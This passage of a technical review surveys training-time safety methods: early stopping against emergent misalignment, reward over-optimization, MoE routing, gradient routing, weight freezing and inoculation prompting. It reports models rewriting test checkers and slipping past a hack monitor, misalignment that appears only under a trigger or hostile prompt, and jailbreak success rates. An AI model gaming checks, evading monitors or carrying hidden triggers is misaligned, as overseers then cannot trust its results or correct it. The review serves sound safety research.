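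In the two-weight model with the example "the answer for (2,1) is 5", let the first weight be a broad habit of giving bad answers and the second a habit limited to one subject. The broad habit gets the larger input because it is already well developed in the model. This makes it more efficient: it can fit the example alone with a weight of 2.5, while the narrow habit would take a weight of 5. Gradient descent from zero ends with weights of 2 and 1, so the broad habit supplies 4 of the 5 units. The two weights grow in the same proportion from the first step, so stopping early would only reduce both by the same proportion.

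If the broad solution is easier in this sense, early stopping can't make a model learn the narrow one. It can help only when the model learns something else first, as it apparently does when trained on insecure code.

### What a safe checkpoint can hide

Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if the difference between the insecure and secure copies has a p-value of at least 0.05, so a checkpoint can be called safe even if the copies differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with the first seed, the gap at the end of training was 1.34 points, but the scores varied so much that it did not count as misalignment, while a smaller gap of 1.02 points did count for Qwen3-235B. Judging by the reported p-value, the gap in the DeepSeek run would have had to be about two points to be significant.

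The method for choosing a checkpoint makes this worse. It starts at the end of training and goes back to the latest checkpoint without a significant difference, so it tends to pick one where the harm has begun but is just too small for the test to detect. A cautious developer would stop earlier, or set a maximum acceptable gap and require evidence that the model's gap is smaller.

The secure copy is also a weak standard. Even without hostile instructions, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code gave misaligned completions 22% of the time, so a checkpoint could do equally badly and still count as safe. The comparison is right for measuring the effect of insecure code, but a developer who wants to release the model needs to know how often it misbehaves in total.

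Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. If a checkpoint produces a dangerous completion once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 720 completions has a 49% chance of containing no dangerous ones.

A single score can also miss important kinds of harm. Either alignment or truthfulness fell in 15 of the runs on insecure code, but both fell in only five of those. Domingues and colleagues tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Someone who stops training when one score drops may be too late to prevent another kind of harm.

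Schreiber and Goldstein then tested whether early stopping had prevented the misalignment or only hidden it. They gave two of the early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. The table shows the share of misaligned completions.

| Model | System prompt | Trained on secure code | Stopped early | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | "Evil" | 36% | 45% | 74% |
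| Qwen3-235B | "Malicious", "evil" or "insecure" | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

The early-stopped DeepSeek model was much closer to the secure copy than to the fully trained one. The early-stopped Qwen model was almost as bad as its fully trained version. It had passed the ordinary test, but the right prompt could already bring out the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise interprets the result as removal of the misalignment in DeepSeek and only suppression in Qwen. With only two models, we can't say which is more common, so a developer should include hostile prompts in the test used to decide when to stop.

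### Looking for a warning sign

Testing every checkpoint takes time, and watching for a signal inside the training process would be easier. Earlier work suggested that misalignment begins with a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights. Rao and colleagues looked for this turn by training a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. A turn appeared around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and it did not consistently match changes in behaviour. The size of the gradient was not a clear warning sign either.

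Another idea is to monitor how far a model moves along the direction in its activations that corresponds to misalignment. This requires that different kinds of bad data push models in the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* gives a counterexample in which removing a misaligned model's own direction made it behave better, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code made it behave worse. A monitor built from one dataset could miss or mismeasure misalignment caused by another.

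If a developer stops too late, it may be possible to train the misalignment away, but this is no substitute for stopping in time. In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and a second round of bad advice no longer had much effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the apparent lasting protection came from that superficial difference. Once the lengths matched, bad advice could misalign the model again.

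Training length can matter even when a developer uses another defence. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% by discouraging changes to a few internal features, but the misalignment returned when fine-tuning went on long enough.

### Stopping in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has an older version of the same problem. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so pushing the score up too far can make the answers worse, which researchers call reward over-optimization.

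Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a stand-in for human judgement. They treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The true reward rose at first and then fell, following the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), the best stopping point, and falls back to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Without a penalty on drift, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the formula holds that far, training for about 2.7 times the best number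 of steps cancels the whole benefit.

Larger reward models and more preference data reduced overoptimization, but a larger language model barely changed the distance at which the true reward peaked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried adding a KL divergence penalty to the reward. The penalty made the model settle sooner but did not improve the true reward at any given KL distance from the starting model. Here, changing the objective achieved no more than early stopping would have, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. In a later experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) got better results by stopping training when a detector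 found reward hacking than by using a KL penalty.

A developer can't see the true reward during training, so it is hard to know when it has peaked. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. The rule treats the true reward and the proxy as directions and requires an upper limit θ on the angle between them. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times its maximum. With a limit of 30°, for example, training stops when this rate drops below half its maximum.

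They tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, and the rule prevented all of these declines. But it stops training as soon as any possible true reward might fall, so it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee also fails if the true angle is larger than the developer's limit, and nobody has a reliable way to set that limit for a large language model.

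Developers of large models have used a simpler version. The final reinforcement learning stage of the reasoning model R1 ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek-AI included rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. This is a borderline example of a lever outside the loss function, because the objective changes after step 1,300, but the reason for the limit is the same as for early stopping. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models and checked answers with rules.

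*EvalStop* (2026) automates early stopping for platforms that run many training jobs. It stops a run based on the model's scores on separate evaluations instead of its reward. In a simulated mix of healthy runs and runs with reward hacking, 98% of its alarms were correct, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs. Stopping every run at a fixed point caused far more false alarms, and waiting for the loss to level off caught only about half as many of the runs with reward hacking. The method has not yet been shown to work on real training runs.

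Such outside evaluations are still needed when a program checks the answers. The program can accept wrong answers, and a model can learn to produce more of them, so that its reward rises while its accuracy falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during this kind of training is generally not enough to detect the wrongly accepted answers. The paper proposes auditing some of the answers independently and using the results to correct the training. A developer who only wants to know when to stop would need the same kind of audit, since the reward can keep rising after accuracy starts to fall.

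## Can architecture, or limits on which weights may change, build safety in?

Early stopping limits how far a model's weights move. A developer can also choose which weights the model has and which data can change each of them. If training on mathematics never changed the weights that produce refusals, fine-tuning could continue for as long as the task required without weakening refusal.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

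One common architecture might provide some of this separation automatically. In an ordinary, dense model, every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. The output of such a layer is

g₁(x)E₁(x) + g₂(x)E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the share the router gives it, which is zero for experts it does not select. An expert with a share of zero does not affect the loss on that token, so its gradient is zero too. If maths problems and harmful requests go to different experts, training on maths should do less damage to refusals.

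Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned four dense models and an MoE counterpart of each on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of responses that GPT-4.1 judged harmful.

| Dense model | Change | MoE model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.75 | Phi3.5-MoE | +0.67 |
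| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | Mixtral-8x7B | +14.18 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | OLMoE-7x1B | −0.42 |
| Average | +6.51 | Average | +3.60 |

Schreiber and Goldstein cite this result as "Rim et al.", a name that apparently comes from the paper's abbreviation for reasoning-induced misalignment. With only four pairs, the average advantage of 2.9 points has a standard error of about 2.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

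The advantage also reversed when Yan and colleagues used longer worked solutions. After training on solutions edited to remove careless reasoning, the rate fell by about 3 points in the dense models but rose by 6.4 points in the MoE models. After training on solutions edited to add careless reasoning, it rose by about 13 points in the dense models and 17 in the MoE models. Mixtral, which uses two of its eight experts for each token, accounts for most of the reversal.

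Even a clear gap between these models would not show that the experts caused it. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion weights per token, which is close to Qwen3-4B, but it has 30 billion in total. The MoE model is larger in every pair, and its developers may also have changed the pretraining data or safety training.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a self-published paper by Fang (2026), *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), which tests the same two Qwen models on jailbreaks. Fang treats their training data and safety training as matched. Attack templates succeeded 6.9% of the time against the MoE model and 17.7% against the dense one. The PAIR attack succeeded 20.0% and 44.0% of the time, respectively. The models still differ in total size, so the larger one might be better at recognising an attack.

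Fang also replaced the router's choices with random ones, and the refusal rate fell from 100% to 8.4%. Fang concludes that the alignment is in the routing. But random routing probably damages most of a model's other abilities too, so the drop in refusals is weak evidence about where safety is stored.

Larger MoE models do become misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are both MoE models, and they were the only two open models that became misaligned with both seeds after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. However, their largest dense open model had only 70 billion weights, so they could not compare these MoE models with a dense model of similar size.

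Their conclusion also depends on counting all of an MoE model's weights. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion weights per token and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion. If only those weights are counted, both models are smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which became misaligned with only one of two seeds. The same results could then be evidence that MoE models are more vulnerable.

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports the opposite trend among three smaller MoE models fine-tuned on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. Sparser models, which use a smaller share of their parameters for each token, became less misaligned. The models came from three different developers, and even a perfect ranking of three models in the predicted direction would occur by chance one time in six.

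A fair test would pretrain dense and MoE models on the same data, give them the same safety training, and repeat both with several seeds. It would need two dense models for each MoE model, one matched on total weights and one on weights used per token. It would also have to account for the extra loss term that MoE training often includes to spread tokens evenly across the experts, because with that term the models differ in objective as well as architecture. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark MoE-Bench partly because earlier work on MoE design often reached conflicting conclusions.

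The router also creates a new weak point. *SafeMoE* reports that refusals in MoE models depend on the router sending harmful requests to certain safety-critical experts, and that harmful fine-tuning changes this routing. After harmful fine-tuning, an OLMoE model had a harmfulness score of 62.0, which a penalty on routing changes reduced to 5.0. An OLMoE model had lost no safety in the maths experiment, so any protection the architecture gives during fine-tuning on harmless data does not extend to harmful data.

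Freezing the experts doesn't prevent bad behaviour either. In *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, training the router alone gave OLMoE a bad behaviour that appeared only after a trigger. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *RASA* that safety training can also lower the attack success rate by changing the routing while leaving the unsafe experts as they were. A later change in routing could bring the unsafe behaviour back.

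### Architectures that people can inspect

Architecture could also help by making a model easier to check. The most important example is reasoning in words. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, processes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a model has 48 layers, it can only do a calculation that needs more than 48 steps in sequence by writing tokens along the way and building on them. Long reasoning therefore leaves text that a person or another program can read.

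Other designs feed the last layer's activations straight back into the model as its next input, so it can reason at length without writing anything. This could make a model more capable, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while 4,096 activations of 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits. Nobody knows how much of that capacity a model could use, but a developer who requires written reasoning gives it up.

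Written reasoning does not make the answers safer by itself. Yan and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off and on:

| Model | Harmful response rate, off | Harmful response rate, on | Maths accuracy, off | Maths accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% | 11.7% | 42.9% |
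| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 42.1% |

Every model answered harmful requests more often when it reasoned first. In many cases, the model focused its reasoning on how to produce what the user wanted, such as a detailed tutorial, and overlooked the harm.

The written reasoning did help explain the problem. Yan and colleagues had another model read it and identify recurring habits, such as looking for easy confirmation or settling for partial compliance. When they inserted these habits at the start of the reasoning, the harmful response rate rose by about 10 points on average. The model's activations were less informative. With reasoning off, a simple classifier could use them to predict whether Qwen3-4B would refuse, but during written reasoning the signals for refusing and complying overlapped.

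This experiment compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, so it does not show how written reasoning differs from hidden reasoning. A model that reasoned in its activations might comply just as often and leave no text explaining why. Even a model that reasons in writing can do shorter calculations within its layers without writing them down, and its text may not describe everything that affected the answer.

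A second approach is to make the network easier to trace by forcing most of its weights to be zero. A unit in a dense layer may have 4,096 inputs, but only about 41 if 1% of the connections remain. Tracing a unit's inputs back through three such sparse layers means following about 69,000 paths instead of 69 billion. This differs from the sparsity of an MoE model, which uses few experts at a time but can have dense connections inside each one.

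Sparsity also reduces capability. A layer with 1% of the connections has 1% of the adjustable weights, so it has to be much wider to learn as much. Graphics processors are built to multiply full matrices, so filling a matrix with zeros saves little computing time. Fixing the number of non-zero weights is a lever outside the loss function, but encouraging zeros with an L1 penalty is not, because the penalty changes the loss. With either method, a traceable network only helps if somebody can recognise a dangerous circuit and knows what to do about it.

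### Choosing which weights learn from which data

An MoE router learns for itself which experts process which tokens. Gradient routing puts that decision in the developer's hands, at least for what each part of the network learns. In its simplest form, the update for an example x is

θ ← θ − η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask m(x) has a 1 for every weight that may learn from the example and a 0 for every weight that may not.

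*Gradient Routing* removes knowledge from a model by adding spare units for the unwanted examples, deleting those units after training, and then briefly training the model on wanted data to repair the damage.

Gradient routing is more interesting when some unwanted examples are unlabelled, because a developer who had labels for all of them could filter them out. Suppose a model's output on a dangerous topic is r + f, where the developer will keep the weight r and delete the weight f. Both weights start at zero, and training moves the output toward 1. Labelled examples update only f, and unlabelled ones update both.

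With labels on 80% of the examples and small steps, f grows five times as fast as r. Training ends at f = 5/6 and r = 1/6, so deleting f leaves only a sixth of the dangerous answer. A filter would remove the labelled examples, but the remaining 20% would still push r to 1 with enough training. Routing does better because f already supplies most of the answer, which leaves little error for r to correct. *Gradient Routing* calls this effect absorption.

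Gradient routing is a borderline lever both because it relies on labels and because, in the same example, its masked update is not the gradient of any loss. On a labelled data point, the ordinary gradient of ½(r + f − 1)² has the same entry, r + f − 1, for both weights, and the mask changes it to (0, r + f − 1). In any gradient, the derivative of the first entry with respect to f must equal the derivative of the second with respect to r, but here they are 0 and 1.

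The first, small experiments used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and the unwanted stories were those that mentioned forests or trees. Whenever some of the unwanted stories lacked labels, routing removed more of the model's knowledge of them than filtering did, but the model also became worse at the other stories.

A test on a 700-million-parameter model routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen units badly damaged the model, raising its loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, slightly more than on biology text. After brief retraining on web text and then on two biology examples, the loss remained 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely reduced the biology gap, so the method had removed more than the ability to predict those tokens.

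### Missing labels, leaks and larger models

*Beyond Data Filtering* reduces the damage by treating three kinds of data differently. Examples clearly labelled as unwanted update only the removable weights, while uncertain examples update all the weights. For a sample of clearly wanted examples, the training program switches the removable weights off, so the model learns to work without them. On those examples the program trains a smaller network, which goes beyond masking the gradient.

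The method also masks the gradients of the weights. The original version blocked gradients as they passed backwards through the activations, which disturbed learning elsewhere and still let some unwanted knowledge into weights the developer meant to keep.

The paper measured leaks by training models on English and Spanish stories and then trying to remove the Spanish. In one run of the 64-million-parameter model, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so 0.7% of the unlabelled text had effectively leaked through. Filtering the training data by label would have let all of it through. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

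In a more realistic test of the method, a 254-million-parameter model was trained on Wikipedia, with labels for biology supplied by an automatic classifier. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same loss on general text. An attacker needed 350 fine-tuning steps to restore the removed knowledge, the same number as for a strict filter that had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Knowledge removed by RMU, a method applied after training, came back in 50 steps. A model without the knowledge can still use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt.

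*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method called GRAM on models of up to 5 billion parameters. GRAM gives the network a small module for each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, which a developer can switch on for trusted users. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Updating the shared weights more often makes the model better at the subject but harder to separate from it.

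Each score is the share of a normal training run that would reach the same loss. In a 26-million-parameter story model, topics that were switched on scored 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. One topic scored 0.61 when it was switched off and 0.65 with filtering. These last two scores are well above zero because a model can learn from other stories most of what it needs to predict the missing topic, so it can still predict a topic fairly well without that topic's module.

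Roland and colleagues found that, with larger models and real dual-use subjects, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and the gap between full and restricted models widened with size. When only part of the data had labels, GRAM removed far more than filtering did. It also resisted an attacker who fine-tuned on about half a million tokens much better than removal after training did. An attacker with more resources could recover more, as with filtered models.

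*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) combines removal with an MoE architecture by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can take out. On Qwen3.5, this lowered the score on a test of dangerous biology from 83.2 to 32.4, where guessing would give about 25, but it also lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 82.4 to 77.2. RMU lowered the biology score only to 44.1 but left general knowledge unchanged. On Gemma 4, RMU did better than the removable experts on both tests. Since attackers can undo RMU quickly, the case for removable experts depends on whether hazardous knowledge is harder to relearn after the experts are removed than after RMU.

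### Routing bad behaviour in reinforcement learning

Gradient routing can also isolate a behaviour. *Gradient Routing* trained an agent in a small grid world to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the training program could check which one it had reached only in some episodes. With an ordinary reward, the agent learned to avoid the ghost in those episodes and seek it in the others. The paper's method routed the checked episodes to separate diamond and ghost modules, then used only the diamond module. It worked about as well with 5% of episodes checked as the other methods did with 30%.

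*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward hacking in language models. Its method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete. Attempts that a monitor flags as hacks update only the second set, while unflagged attempts update both. The model also trains on separate coding problems that have no loophole, with the second set switched off.

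They tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with number puzzles in which the model could rewrite the program that checked its answer. The monitor detected only the crudest hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. Lowering the reward for flagged attempts eliminated that hack, but the model learned to remove a rule from the test instead, and did so in about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have wrongly concluded that the hacking had stopped.

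With GRAFT, the full model used the crude hack in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the second set of neurons reduced hacking of every kind to almost zero. In tests where no hacks were possible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. Without the mask, deleting the same neurons left a hacking rate of about 22%. Ward and colleagues used eight seeds for GRAFT and three for each alternative.

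This is strong evidence that a developer can sometimes gain by leaving the objective unchanged. The penalty and the mask used the same monitor, but the penalty rewarded the model for hacks the monitor missed. Under GRAFT, a flagged hack still earned full reward, so evading the monitor brought no advantage.

It may have helped that the monitor detected the hack that was easiest for the model. The model could earn full reward with that hack, so training put little pressure on it to learn the others. If the monitor had missed the easiest hack, nothing would have directed that hack to the removable neurons. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, detecting some forms of a hack was enough to suppress the rest, but only when GRAFT also penalised flagged attempts while the second set was switched off. This version therefore changed both the gradient and the objective.

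### Keeping fine-tuning away from refusals

LoRA limits how the weights can change, but this alone offers little protection. Soligo, Turner and colleagues made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct broadly misaligned with nine LoRA additions of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. A rank-1 addition to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has only 8,192 trainable numbers.

The direction of an update can matter more than its size. If harmful requests have the input (1,1) in the two-weight model, its output for them is a + b. Both weights start at 2, and the model refuses reliably as long as this output stays at 4. Fine-tuning then trains it to output 7 for the input (2,1).

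| What the developer freezes | Final weights (a, b) | Answer for (2,1) | Output for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2.4, 2.2) | 7 | 4.6 |
| The weight a | (2, 3) | 7 | 5 |
| The sum a + b | (3, 1) | 7 | 4 |

Freezing one weight harms refusal more than freezing neither, because the other weight has to move further. Freezing the sum of the two weights protects refusal completely and still lets the model learn the task. But if the new task also included the input (1,1), freezing the sum would prevent the model from learning it.

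Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply this idea to language models with a method called WSR-Tune. They run the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and find the directions in which the inputs to each weight matrix W are strongest. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, they rewrite the weights as

W̃ = WU

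Each entry of W̃ is a combination of the original weights, such as a + b. The method measures how sensitive the loss on refusals is to each entry, freezes the most sensitive 10%, and fine-tunes the rest. The table compares this with full fine-tuning on maths and with SN-Tune, an earlier method that freezes neurons linked to safety. The rates are averages over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

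| Model | Attack success, full fine-tuning | Attack success, SN-Tune | Attack success, WSR-Tune | Maths accuracy, WSR-Tune against full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.8% | 27.2% | 6.9% | −2.2 points |
| Llama-2 13B | 10.0% | 29.0% | 1.4% | +3.6 points |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 8.7% | 21.8% | 6.4% | +0.9 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.3% | 54.4% | 5.6% | +1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.6% | 37.6% | 2.7% | +3.5 points |
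| Gemma-2 9B | 5.4% | 36.9% | 5.0% | +1.1 points |

Only the two Llama-2 models improved by more than 5.8 points, the rough threshold for single runs on the same base model, although the other models had less room to improve. The change of coordinates may also matter less than the freezing. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, freezing the most sensitive of the original weights lowered the rate to 9.2%, and the new coordinates lowered it by only another 2.3 points. The new coordinates made a larger difference on a different safety-tuned version of Llama-2, where freezing 10% of the original weights gave a rate of 34.0% and freezing 10% in the new coordinates gave 14.7%.

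WSR-Tune is a strict lever during fine-tuning, because it freezes the same entries for every example. The developer uses safety data beforehand to choose which entries to freeze, so a fair comparison has to give other methods the same data. If training uses Adam, rewriting the weights also changes the optimizer's steps, which could explain part of the difference.

Safe LoRA is applied after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and projects the finished update onto the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned version. It is therefore an edit to the model rather than a training lever. In *AsFT*'s tests on data with between 0% and 20% harmful examples, Safe LoRA reduced the average harmful response rate from 21.5% to 6.8%, while accuracy on the intended task fell from 83.3% to 81.0%. With 20% harmful examples, the harmful response rate was still 20.0%.

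SN-Tune was worse than no protection on all six models, which is a reason to be cautious about choosing weights by their apparent importance. But Kim, Won and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method, which may explain some of the differences in safety.

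## How do these levers compare with changing the data or the loss?

Freezing weights, stopping early and lowering the learning rate all restrict how far or in which direction training can change a model. A developer can instead add a penalty to the loss or change the training examples. Researchers have compared several of these alternatives directly on emergent misalignment, so it is the best problem for judging the levers.

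### Penalties and safe examples during fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues looked for defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2026). They trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. A good defence had to let the model learn the customer's data, including the bad answers, without the bad behaviour spreading to other subjects.

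Two of the four defences tested are penalties. The first adds to the loss a multiple of the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and those of the model in training. The second penalises changes in the activations. The third defence, preventive steering, adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, so that training doesn't have to build the trait into the weights. The fourth mixes in safe examples from a general dataset, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data.

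The table averages their results over the four datasets. A high figure in the "trained subject" columns means the model learned its training data. The inoculation prompt is an instruction to be evil, used only during training.

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions, 7B | Misaligned in trained subject, 7B | Misaligned on general questions, 32B | Misaligned in trained subject, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
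| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| Random safe examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

The figures come from single runs, so the small differences between the best defences mean little. But only the safe examples cut general misalignment by more than 80% in both models while preserving nearly all of the learning.

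To select the safe examples, Kaczér and colleagues used several models that they had deliberately misaligned on other datasets. They scored each example by

(L_bad − L_good) / (L_good + ε)

L_good is the loss of the aligned model on the answer, L_bad is the average loss of the misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. A high score means a misaligned model would be unlikely to give that answer. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so the final version excludes refusals.

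In the two-weight model, an added example can remove a broad habit of giving bad answers, while an L2 penalty only shrinks it. The first weight is again the broad habit, and the second is a habit limited to one subject. Training on "the answer for (2,1) is 5" leads to weights of (2,1). An L2 penalty with coefficient 5 leads to (1, 0.5), which halves both habits, just as stopping after the first step did. Now add one safe example from another subject, "the answer for (1,0) is 0". Only the weights (0,5) fit both examples, so the model fully learns the narrow habit and doesn't learn the broad one.

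This difference matters most for medical advice. Early stopping failed there because no model learned 90% of the data before becoming misaligned. In the 7-billion-parameter model, selected safe examples reduced misalignment from 19.8% to 1.5% after training on bad medical advice, without reducing the number of bad medical answers. The two experiments used different models and tests, but those differences probably don't explain so large a contrast.

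The KL penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented arithmetic problems in which the symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean division. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, but adding the KL penalty kept accuracy at 1% or less. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task that was rare in the model's earlier training, answering questions in Faroese.

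In reinforcement learning on school maths, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence, to 88% with the KL penalty, and to between 91% and 94% with safe examples mixed in. With preventive steering, it fell to 38%.

For fine-tuning on harmless data, the gap between levers and data is smaller. Averaged over three models, *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* reports a harmful score of 37.4% after standard fine-tuning, 26.2% for SafeInstr, which adds safety examples, and 23.1% for its own borderline lever. The lever's 3.1-point lead over SafeInstr could be due to chance, since by the rough yardstick for fine-tuning seeds, a difference between three-model averages would need to be about 3.4 points to stand out from seed variation. The lever also needs more computation per training step and its own safety data.

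### Misalignment that appears only with a trigger

Mixing in good data may hide some misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. On the usual questions, at most 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. They then added a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. With this prompt, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the same questions 22.3% of the time.

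The trigger need not involve code. After training on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, GPT-4o answered normally when asked about boredom on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the best defence in the table above is also a form of mixing, so similar triggers could remain despite its low rates.

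One experiment by Dubiński and colleagues suggests that order matters here. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful answers. With the Python prompt, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. Insecure code made up about 38% of the training examples (6,000 of 16,000), but mixed datasets with 20% and 90% insecure code gave much higher rates of 22.3% and 25.0%. The experiment was not designed to test order, and the amount of training may differ between the runs. Still, the large gap is consistent with the pretraining result that safety text protects better when it comes last, and a proper test would take little compute.

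### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then remove the prompt after training. They first tried this on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

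They suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. In the two-weight model, if a prompt already raises the output from 0 to 4 when the target is 5, the error shrinks from −5 to −1 and the first step is a fifth as large. Placebo prompts support this explanation. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not any flaw in the code did not prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code.

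Schreiber and Goldstein report that inoculation reduced misaligned answers in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. Models trained with the prompt still wrote insecure code, so they had kept the narrow skill. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, inoculation removed 85% of the misalignment in the larger Qwen model but only 39% in the smaller one.

Inoculation also blocked subliminal learning. Training on number sequences from an owl-loving teacher raised GPT-4.1's preference for owls from about 10% to 25%, and a prompt that mentioned owls prevented this. Oddly, a prompt about hating owls also worked, but one about loving birds did not. Inoculation requires the developer to know which trait to name, whereas changing the base model would prevent most subliminal learning without that knowledge.

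Finding a good prompt can be difficult. In tests on insecure code, Tan and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment by calling the model "malicious", but calling it "evil" was much less effective. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt works better if it strongly brings out the trait before training, though the correlation is noisy. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, possibly because the untrained model refused.

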